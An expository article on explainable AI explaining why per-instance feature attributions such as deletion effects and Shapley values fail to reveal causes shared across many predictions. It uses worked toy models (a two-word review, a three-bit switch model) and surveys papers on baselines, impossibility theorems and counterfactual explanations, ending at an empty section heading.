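# Finding causes of a model's predictions that hold across many inputs

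## What it means to explain one prediction, and what it means to explain many

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Such a model might sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, or estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples, and reading those numbers seldom explains why the model classified a particular review as unfavourable. Most explanation methods instead change part of one input, run the model again and record how much the output changes.

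The result is a statement about one input. But people who build or inspect models often want a cause that many predictions share, and an explanation procedure that stays correct on inputs not used to build it. Getting these is hard partly because "effect", "average" and "cause" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

### Changing one part of one input

The *target model*, written $f$, is the trained model whose predictions need explaining. Its input $x$ consists of *features*, such as the words of a review or the income and debts on a loan application. An *instance* is one input together with its prediction. An *intervention* sets a feature to a chosen value, leaves the others unchanged and recomputes the output. An *attribution score* is a number that represents one feature's share in the prediction for one instance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,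 2026) describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into such shares.

The simplest score is the *individual effect*, the change in the output for one instance when one feature changes:

$$\Delta_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{i \to b})$$

Here $x_{i \to b}$ is the same input with feature $i$ set to a baseline value $b$. For a word in a text, the easiest baseline is to delete the word. The example below uses the two-word review "not bad" and a classifier that outputs the probability that a review is favourable. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

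| Words left in the review | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

Deleting "not" takes the output from 0.70 to 0.10, so the individual effect of "not" is 0.60. Deleting "bad" instead takes the output from 0.70 to 0.40, so the effect of "bad" is 0.30. By this measure, "bad" makes the review look more favourable, which is correct about this classifier on this review, though it would be an odd claim about English.

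A different baseline gives a different effect. If the intervention swaps "bad" for "good", and the classifier gives "not good" a score of 0.15, the effect of "bad" becomes 0.55. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that it only makes sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output after specifying what the input should be instead.

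### Averaging over the other features of one instance

Deleting one feature at a time underestimates the importance of features that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the output may stay high when either word is deleted, so both get a measured effect close to zero. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same point about two perfectly correlated features, each of which looks unimportant when only that one is dropped.

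The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on it. Write $F$ for the set of features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

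The bracket is the change from adding feature $i$ to the subset $S$, and the fraction is the weight that results from adding the features in every possible order and averaging. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half:

- "not": ½(0.40 − 0.50) + ½(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.25
- "bad": ½(0.10 − 0.50) + ½(0.70 − 0.40) = −0.05

The two Shapley values add up to 0.20, the difference between the scores for the empty review (0.50) and the full one (0.70). Deletion effects need not add up to this difference, and here they total 0.90. The classifier and the review are the same, but "bad" has a deletion effect of +0.30 and a Shapley value of −0.05. The signs differ because deletion only compares the full review with the review minus one word, while the Shapley value also counts the effect of "bad" when "not" is missing.

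Lundberg and Lee state that no other scores of this additive kind satisfy three conditions, one of which is that the scores sum to the prediction. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) argues that this uniqueness claim is not correct without modification. For anyone using the scores, the choice of $v$ probably matters more. Unlike a word in a text, the income field in a loan application can't simply be removed, so whoever chooses $v$ has to decide what to put in its place.

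Janzing and colleagues show how much depends on this with a function of two binary features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Take the input (1, 1). Lundberg and Lee's definition fills gaps *conditionally*, with values that go along with the known features in the data. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ then reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$ while $v(\varnothing) = ½$, and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼, even though the function never uses $x_2$. If we instead set $x_2$ to 1 by intervention and let $x_1$ vary as it usually does, $v(\{2\})$ stays at ½ and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the second calculation is the right one for a causal question, which seems correct when the question is what the model uses. SHAP software often computed the second anyway, as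 an approximation to the first.

Shapley values can mislead even when features are independent. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at or below zero, and features 3 and 4 otherwise. For an instance on the first branch, the model does not use features 3 and 4. Their Shapley values are still proportional to $a_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, where $a_i$ is the feature's coefficient on the other branch, because some of the subsets in the Shapley sum let feature 6 vary, which can switch the model to that branch. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a failure of the method. One could reply that a Shapley value explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction, and the other branch affects that average. Either way, the scores should not be read as a list of the features the model used on that instance.

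### Averaging over many instances

The *average effect* of a feature is the mean of its individual effects over a stated set of $n$ instances:

$$\bar{\Delta}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_i\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Suppose the set contains two reviews, "not bad" and "bad". The effect of "bad" is 0.30 in the first and 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 in the second, so its average effect is −0.05. The Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" is also −0.05, because it averages the same two differences, but there the −0.40 comes from a fragment of one review rather than from a review that somebody wrote. If the set had a hundred more reviews reading "bad", the average effect would drop to about −0.39, while the Shapley value would stay the same.

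Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, ran this kind of experiment on sentences from film reviews. They erased a word, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that a classifier gave to the correct label, and averaged over every test sentence containing the word. A positive score means that the classifier does worse without the word, and a negative score means that it does better. For their most accurate network, "best" averaged about 4.9, but it scored −0.80 in one unfavourable review, which recommends low expectations as the best way to enjoy the film.

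Global importance scores often nest one average inside the other. Covert and colleagues define a method called SAGE, in which the payoff is the reduction in the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They compute a feature's global score as

$$\phi_i^{\text{global}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\phi_i(x,y)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value inside the brackets averages over subsets of one instance's features, and the expectation averages over instances $x$ with their correct answers $y$. SAGE therefore measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, which can differ from how much the feature changes the output.

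A more common method, according to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), is to average the absolute values of the SHAP scores over a sample, which ranks features by size but discards direction. For the deletion effects of "bad" in the two reviews above, this gives 0.35, which doesn't show that the word pushes the output up in one review and down in the other. The loss of direction also shows up in practice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 sentences to compare how well per-sentence and global scores predict the effect of switching a feature off. The features are units extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many mostly inactive parts. When the comparison was restricted to features active in the sentence, the per-sentence scores kept their advantage in predicting the direction of the change but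 lost it in predicting the size.

### What a shared cause is

A person would want to know that "bad" lowers the toy classifier's score unless "not" comes before it, and neither average shows this. This pattern is a *shared cause*, meaning a factor, or a rule for picking factors, that accounts for the predictions on many instances. A shared cause can be one fixed feature, such as a director's name that raises the score wherever it occurs, or a rule that picks out different words in different reviews. Proposing a shared cause means making a claim about each instance in a stated set, so a single review can count against it. An average effect of −0.05, by contrast, is compatible with almost any result in the next review.

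Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, give one way of making the idea exact. They look for a region $A$ of possible inputs and a region $B$ of possible outputs such that being in $A$ is both *sufficient* for an output in $B$ (inputs in $A$ produce it) and *necessary* (inputs outside $A$ do not). To score a pair, they draw inputs at random from inside $A$ and from outside it and multiply two fractions:

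$$\widehat{\text{PNS}}(A,B) = \Pr\bigl[f(x) \in B \mid x \in A\bigr] \times \Pr\bigl[f(x) \notin B \mid x \notin A\bigr]$$

PNS stands for "probability of necessity and sufficiency". If 90 per cent of the inputs inside $A$ give an output in $B$, and 80 per cent of the inputs outside $A$ do not, the score is 0.72.

If $A$ is the set of all inputs on which the model gives an output in $B$, the score is a perfect 1, but we learn nothing. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues restrict $A$ to shapes that a simple formula can describe. The definition of a shared cause has to require a short description, since otherwise a list of all the predictions would qualify.

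Another problem is that they draw whole inputs from the data, so features that occur together in the data stay together. In Janzing's example, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the function uses only $x_1$, the region "$x_2 = 1$" scores a perfect 1. A high score shows that a region predicts the output well, but to show that the features defining the region produce the output, one has to vary them independently of the features they occur with.

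An *explainer* is a procedure or trained network that takes an instance and returns an explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the target model does under intervention. An explainer generalises if its explanations stay faithful on *held-out inputs*, which its builders used only for testing. Having such an explainer is not the same as knowing a shared cause, because a network might pick out the right words in every new review even if nobody can state the rule it follows. *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names the search for causes that generalise across instances as one of the major challenges in applying causal inference to explanation.

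Wu and colleagues use the phrase "common causes", which has an older meaning. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle: if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, some third factor causes both, and the correlation disappears once one takes that factor into account. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that usually erupt together, presumably from a common source. A shared cause of predictions is a factor of the same kind at work in many separate runs of one model, and it need not be a third thing behind two others. Both senses can appear in closely related work, as Janzing and colleagues use "common cause" in the older sense, for a hidden variable that makes two input features correlated.

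### Causes in the model and causes in the world

All the effects so far are effects on the output of a computation. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, and add that this output is "not a property of the external world". If a model predicts drownings from ice-cream sales, raising the sales figure in the input raises the prediction, so the figure is a cause of the prediction. But selling more ice cream does not cause more drownings. Hot weather increases both, which makes it a common cause in Reichenbach's sense.

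Under some conditions, an effect in the model does indicate a cause in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study binary features. They define a feature's individual effect as the predicted probability when the feature is 1 minus the predicted probability when it is 0, with everything else fixed, and they average this effect over a dataset. They state a theorem that, under four conditions, the average is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome.

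- The data come from a causal graph, and the statistical independences in the data are exactly those that the graph implies. (The name for this is also "faithfulness", confusingly.)
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features precisely.
- No feature is itself an effect of the outcome.
- No relevant variable is missing from the data.

The last condition can be relaxed slightly. If a direct cause is missing but one of its own causes or effects is among the features, that feature acts as a proxy for it, though this produces some false positives. If there is no such proxy, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal interpretation. In their simulations with 40 variables and a logistic regression model, the agreement between true direct causes and features with non-zero averages fell from 83 to 70 per cent as the number of such missing causes rose from two to six.

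The "if and only if" is also slightly too strong. A feature that raises the prediction by 0.2 on half of the instances and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half may be a direct cause even though its average is zero. The first condition excludes some of these cancellations, but not all when the features are correlated, and the proof doesn't address this case. It is therefore safer to infer that a feature is a direct cause from a non-zero average than to infer that it isn't from an average of zero.

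One of their experiments shows that a model's predictions can depend on something that does not directly cause the outcome. In a simulated car-insurance dataset, the cost of a claim depends directly on the damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on it, and both reached 98.6 per cent accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six largest average effects all came from damage and theft. In the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, though it is not a direct cause of the cost. Someone studying insurance claims should discard that result, but someone studying the random forest should keep it because it describes what the forest's predictions depend on.

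### Who needs which explanation

An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs an explanation of that one decision. If a short credit history led to the refusal, learning that income matters most on average is little help. In *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) use one effect to explain single predictions and its average to explain the whole model, and they note that an individual effect may not follow the average. The applicant may also need to know about causes in the world. Changing the income field in the input leaves every other field alone, whereas taking a better-paid job also resets the number of years with the current employer.

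*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sorts such questions by whether they concern the data, the model or one decision, and argues that complete answers to all of them require the true causal model of the relevant system. That requirement is reasonable for the applicant's question about what to change. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs much less. The auditor can change the postcode in many applications and see which decisions change.

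The auditor does need to examine many applications, and a developer looking for a *shortcut*, a feature that tracks the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on the task, likewise needs to examine many inputs. After finding the shortcut in one prediction, the developer still has to know which other inputs the model uses it on in order to repair the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with language models that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a change to a model's internal state would have made it refuse one prompt that had slipped past its safeguards. This shows what the change does for that prompt, but it supports no claim about other prompts without further assumptions about how the model works. An average over a set of prompts can show that the intervention changes the refusal rate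 under the conditions tested, but not that it will work on a new kind of attack.

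## Why individual effects do not add up to a shared cause

In the film-review example, "bad" raised the score in one review and lowered it in another, and its average effect did not show that "not" caused the difference. The same thing happens in a model small enough that we can list all its inputs and check every number by hand.

### A model with a switch

The model takes three bits, $g$, $a$ and $b$. It outputs $a$ when $g=0$ and $b$ when $g=1$:

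$$f(g,a,b) = (1-g)\,a + g\,b$$

So $g$ selects which of the other two bits affects the output. The bits are independent and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so all eight inputs are equally likely. The effect of a bit here is the output when that bit is 1 minus the output when it is 0, with the other two bits unchanged.

| $g$ | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Effect of $g$ | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
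|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | | **Average** | 0.5 | **0** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $1-g$, raising $b$ changes it by $g$, and raising $g$ changes it by $b-a$. The switch $g$ affects the output on four of the eight inputs, but raising it raises the output on two of them and lowers it on the other two, so its average effect is zero. A model that ignores $g$ and always outputs $(a+b)/2$ has the same three average effects.

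Averaging absolute values raises $g$'s score to 0.5, but $a$ and $b$ also score 0.5. Every bit also scores 0.5 in a majority vote, which outputs whichever value at least two of the bits have. The scores therefore don't distinguish this model, where one bit does a different job from the other two, from a majority vote, where all three are interchangeable.

Looking for features that correlate with the output would not find the switch either. The output is 1 on half of the inputs with $g=0$ and half of those with $g=1$, so $g$ alone does not help predict it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that variables can carry information together that none carries alone, and that importance measures that consider one variable at a time miss this information.

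### One prediction can have several correct explanations

Another way to explain a prediction is to name the features that determine it. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a set of features a sufficient reason for a prediction if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever the values of the other features.

For the input $g=0$, $a=1$, $b=1$, the output is 1. The set $\{g,a\}$ is sufficient because, with $g=0$ and $a=1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$. The set $\{a,b\}$ is also sufficient, because both bits are 1 and the output is 1 whichever one the switch $g$ selects. No single bit is sufficient. The prediction therefore has two correct explanations of the same size, and one of them leaves out the switch.

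*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest sufficient set, since one instance may have several sets of different sizes from which nothing can be dropped. That preference can't break a tie. A common procedure starts from all the features and drops them one at a time for as long as the rest stay sufficient. On this input it ends with $\{a,b\}$ if it tries to drop $g$ first, and with $\{g,a\}$ if it tries $b$ first, so the explanation depends on the order in which somebody listed the features. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sets for one input can grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. (Circuits, the subsets of a model's internal parts that reproduce a behaviour, can have the same ambiguity.)

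If $b$ changes to 0, the output is still 1, but $\{a,b\}$ no longer fixes it, because flipping the switch would change it to 0. Only $\{g,a\}$ does. Across all eight inputs, "$a$ and $b$" is a correct explanation on the four where the two bits agree, and "$g$ and the bit it selects" is correct on all eight. Requiring one rule for every input therefore rules out "$a$ and $b$", which the first input allowed.

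This happens only if the rule has to be short. "Name $a$ and $b$ if they agree, and otherwise name $g$ and the selected bit" is also correct on every input and never names more than two bits. But any rule that is correct on every input has to name $g$ at least when $a$ and $b$ differ, and the simplest such rule names $g$ on every input.

A rule that picks out different features in different inputs differs from one fixed set of features for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues study fixed sets and prove that every model has exactly one minimal set that is sufficient on all inputs. This set contains every feature that, when changed alone, can change the output for at least one input. In the three-bit model all three bits qualify, so the set is $\{g,a,b\}$, which is correct but useless because it excludes nothing. Uniqueness makes the search easier in some models. For decision trees, finding the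 smallest set that works for all inputs takes polynomial time, while finding the smallest set for a single input is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. For linear models, the single-input set is easier to find.

### Effects that depend on context

The effect of $a$ is 1 or 0 depending on $g$, but a list of individual effects doesn't include that reason. A feature's average behaviour is usually shown with a partial dependence plot, which plots the model's average output as that feature takes different values. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a flat curve can mean the feature has no influence or has opposite influences in different parts of the data. The curve for $g$ is flat at 0.5. The paper also uses this ambiguity to manipulate the plots.

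*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that measures how much such curves leave out. Its example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days, so one average curve for the hour describes neither kind of day. One curve per feature accounts for 70.3 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions. Separate curves for different regions of the data, chiefly for working and non-working days, raise this to 90.2 per cent. In the three-bit model the corresponding figures are 50 and 100 per cent, because $(a+b)/2$ is wrong by half a unit whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, and splitting the inputs by $g$ removes the error.

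Splitting works if someone can find the right feature to split on. The package searches the input features for it, and an alternative is to cluster inputs by their explanations. An interaction belongs to all the features involved, so a table of scores per feature could easily count it twice. For example, once the package has split the hour's curve by type of day, it rejects splitting the working-day feature by hour as redundant, because both splits describe the same interaction.

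In some cases, no method that only changes inputs can identify the cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her. If her credit were good, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Both individual effects are zero, yet her gender seems to be the reason, since nobody looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues reach this conclusion by changing her gender while holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. Without holding that fact fixed, their method ranks her credit above her gender.

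Adding more applicants would not help here. The bank approves exactly those who are male and have good credit, and the two features play the same role in this condition. A bank that checked credit first and gender second would make the same decision on every application. The two banks differ only in the order of their internal steps, so an explanation that mentions the order requires access to those steps or a causal model of them.

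### Features that go together

Suppose $a$ always equals $b$ in the data. Then the model with the switch, a model that always outputs $a$, and a model that always outputs $b$ agree on every real input. No measure of accuracy can distinguish them, and small chance differences in training may determine which one a developer gets.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two features correlate and play symmetrical roles in the data, equally good models exist that rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then match each model, stay the same under retraining and order every pair of features at once. In their account of gradient boosting, a method that adds decision trees one after another, the random seed determines which of the two features the first tree uses, and that feature absorbs the signal they share, leaving less for the other. Of the 77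 public datasets they surveyed, 68 per cent had some rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models reduces reversals to below 1 per cent, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied.

That average describes the training procedure. An auditor who has to explain the one model a bank uses wants the ranking for that model, even if retraining would reverse it. The result matters more to someone who wants to claim that a factor found in one model will also influence the next version.

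Correlation also makes a single model's scores ambiguous. The Shapley value allows missing features to be filled in either by intervention or from what usually accompanies the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that these two methods agree only when features are independent. A feature can also affect the predictions without being related to the thing predicted. If a model estimates the weight of some flour from the reading of a scale and the weight of the bowl, it should subtract the bowl's weight from the reading. The bowl's weight is unrelated to the flour's, but changing it changes the estimate. *cc-Shapley* calls such a feature a *suppressor variable*, an established term, and counts its high score as an error. The score would be an error in a claim about flour, but the bowl's weight is a real cause of the model's output.

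### Baselines

An individual effect compares a feature's actual value with some other value, so a fixed baseline gives different comparisons for different inputs. When $g=a=b=1$ and the baseline is 0 for all three bits, the effects are 0 for $g$, 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. If the baseline is 1, all three effects are 0 because the input already equals the baseline. Adding up such effects over many inputs therefore mixes how the model works with how far each input is from the baseline.

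*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) illustrates this with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so changing the baseline changes the total they divide up. A variable may look important only because its value is furthest from the baseline.

Sufficient sets have the same weakness. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three versions of sufficiency, which require the prediction to stay the same when the remaining features are set to fixed baseline values, drawn from a distribution, or given any values within a given range. With $g=a=b=1$ and a baseline of zeros, keeping only $a$ gives the input $(0,1,0)$ and an output of 1, while keeping only $b$ gives $(0,0,1)$ and an output of 0. The baseline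 resets the switch to 0, which makes the model select $a$. The smallest explanation under the baseline version is therefore $a$, although the switch selects $b$ on the actual input. If the other two bits are fair coin tosses, keeping either $a$ or $b$ alone preserves the output with probability 0.75. Only the strictest version, in which the other bits may take any value, requires two bits.

The baseline also affects the tests that people use to rank explanation methods. In the *deletion* test, one replaces the features that a method ranks highest and measures how quickly the output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on an image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this happens even for linear models. Setting feature $i$, with weight $w_i$,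 to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average. With weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 5, zeroing removes 2 and 5, but the noise adds 1 and 0.5 on average, so the order of the two features reverses.

Explanation methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute much of such disagreement to choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline.

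### Inputs unlike any real data

Removing a feature often produces an input unlike those in the model's training data, so there is no reason to expect a sensible output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. Masking systematically shifts predictions towards "healthy" across many scans. An effect measured this way therefore combines the loss of the region's content with the model's response to black patches.

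Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a small correction of the form $Wz+b$ to its output scores $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$ on pairs of clean and masked inputs so that the corrected output for the masked input matches the classifier's answer for the clean one. On the brain scans, this improved the rankings from two common explanation methods. Because the correction uses only the output scores, it can remove an overall bias towards "healthy" but cannot identify which region was missing. Strictly speaking, the resulting explanations describe the classifier plus the correction.

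More natural replacements have a drawback too. Picard and colleagues tested existing baselines on images and found that none both removed the information and kept the picture close to real data. Partial dependence plots have a similar problem with tabular data. According to *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026), these plots evaluate the model on implausible combinations when features depend on each other, and a related method, accumulated local effects, avoids this. It makes only small changes near real data points.

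The three-bit model shows why staying close to the data is not enough. If $a$ always equals $b$ in the data, inputs on which they differ are unnatural, but $g$ has an effect only on those inputs. An investigator who avoids them will never find the switch. This matters if such inputs could turn up after the model goes into use, and in that case they are the ones to test.

### Parts that do not correspond

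Averaging an effect over inputs assumes that the parts of one input correspond to the parts of another. This is true of loan applications, where the income field always means the same thing, but not of sentences, where words in the same position can play different roles. The third word is the verb in "The war lasted from 1453" and part of the subject in "The Black Plague lasted from 1346".

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) deal with this inside language models in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Where sentences differ in length, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and then average over the role. They also measured what goes wrong when adding up each internal connection's scores over all the words, regardless of position. A connection that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another ends up at zero, just as $g$ did,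 though here the cancellation happens within one sentence. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the list of the top 1 per cent of connections, whereas lists made by a single method from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent.

Aligning by role also fixes the averages in the three-bit model. Instead of averaging over the positions $a$ and $b$, we can average over "the selected bit" and "the other bit". Raising the selected bit changes the output by 1 on all eight inputs, and raising the other changes it by 0 on all eight, so the individual effects no longer cancel. But assigning these roles requires knowing what $g$ does, which is most of what we wanted to discover. For ordinary sentences, we can take candidate roles from grammar without knowing anything about the model, but we still have to test whether the model treats two grammatical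 subjects alike.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Better scores may not resolve these difficulties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large family of scores has a limit even for one input. The family consists of methods with two properties and includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

- A method is *complete* if the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline inputs.
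- It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what it would be for its own function alone.

The user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly from its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline inputs lie outside the small neighbourhood around that value, and that the set of models the user considers possible includes functions that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and bend in simple ways outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

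Let the *specificity* of a test be the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and the *sensitivity* the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then any test that uses only the scores at that input satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee anything better than guessing.

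A model with one feature is enough to see why. Suppose the feature is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so completeness requires its score to be $f(0)-f(1)$. One model's output rises from 0 at the input to 0.2 a little to the right, then falls back to 0 by the baseline. Another model's output falls from 0 to −0.2, then climbs back to 0. The feature's score is zero in both models, although a small increase in the feature from 0 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the feature has no influence, and changing either model's output at the baseline can give the feature any score.

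This is a worst case over models, so the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to determine which direction to move a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on the image datasets.

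The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Some later papers describe it wrongly. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions. Caraker and colleagues present it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP, for example, satisfies both.

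It also leaves a good deal possible. If the model is linear, the scores are reliable. The slope correctly detects sensitivity to changes that are small enough. And one can always run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability at least

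$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

after $n$ runs. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs are enough for 92 per cent. For ten features at once, they put the cost of exceeding 90 per cent at roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

The theorem covers only the scores at one input, which is its important gap for shared causes. It shows that each score by itself may give no information about how the model behaves nearby, but not that combining explanations from many inputs must fail. In the one-feature example, completeness means that the scores at all inputs together give the whole curve up to a constant. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers another way forward by scoring groups of features. It proves that scores for separate features fail even on very simple functions if some of the features correlate, but it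 also has a positive result for group scores.

### Whether one counterfactual explains anything

Some explanations give a changed input that would have led to a different decision, instead of scores. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and applies for a loan. The bank's model rejects his application, and the explanation he receives is that he would have got the loan if he earned $35,000 and everything else were unchanged.

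They argue that this explains very little. The model might ignore his income until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The statement is compatible with both possibilities, and it doesn't show which features matter most or how they interact. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that an explanation needs both a general relation between causes and effect and particular counterfactuals that follow from it. The relation must be approximately true and continue to hold when somebody intervenes on the causes. They remark that physicists would not accept a list of counterfactuals in place of the governing equation.

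In the three-bit model, setting $g$ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 on the input $(0,0,1)$ and from 1 to 0 on $(0,1,0)$. Each result is correct for its own input, but generalising from either one gives the wrong prediction for the other. The formula for $f$ gives both results.

However, the relation White and d'Avila Garcez ask for can be quite local. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's outputs around one instance and checks it against real counterfactuals. In one example, the model gives a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the record to "married" raises this to 0.57, and the equation predicts 0.61. Such an equation can be used to answer many questions about that person, but it may be wrong for another person. Their argument shows that an explanation needs some general relation, but not how many instances the relation has to cover.

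However, Mr Jones may not want to understand the model. Counterfactual explanations were proposed both to help people understand a decision and to tell them what to change, and White and d'Avila Garcez direct their criticism at the first aim. If an income of $35,000 would get Mr Jones his loan, he can act on that without knowing how the bank treats anybody else. Running the model once with that income is enough to check whether it would approve him.

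People act on an explanation outside the model, where changing one feature can change another. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives the example of a bank that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant's savings are 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit, so someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. But if the bank says that this income and deposit are sufficient, the applicant may feel free to spend 20,000 of the savings, and will then be refused. Beckers proposes that an explanation list the variables that must be left alone as well as those to change.

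Under the same equations, a counterfactual can be true of the model and still be poor advice. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 15,000 has savings of 30,000 and falls short of the model's threshold by 25,000. With savings held fixed, the model requires an income above 75,000. In reality, a higher income also increases savings, so any income above 60,000 is enough. This applicant needs to know only that figure, but someone with a deposit of 5,000 would need an income above 80,000. To get both answers from one source, we need the rule that 2.5 times income plus 5 times the deposit must exceed 225,000.

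## Combining explanations that have already been computed

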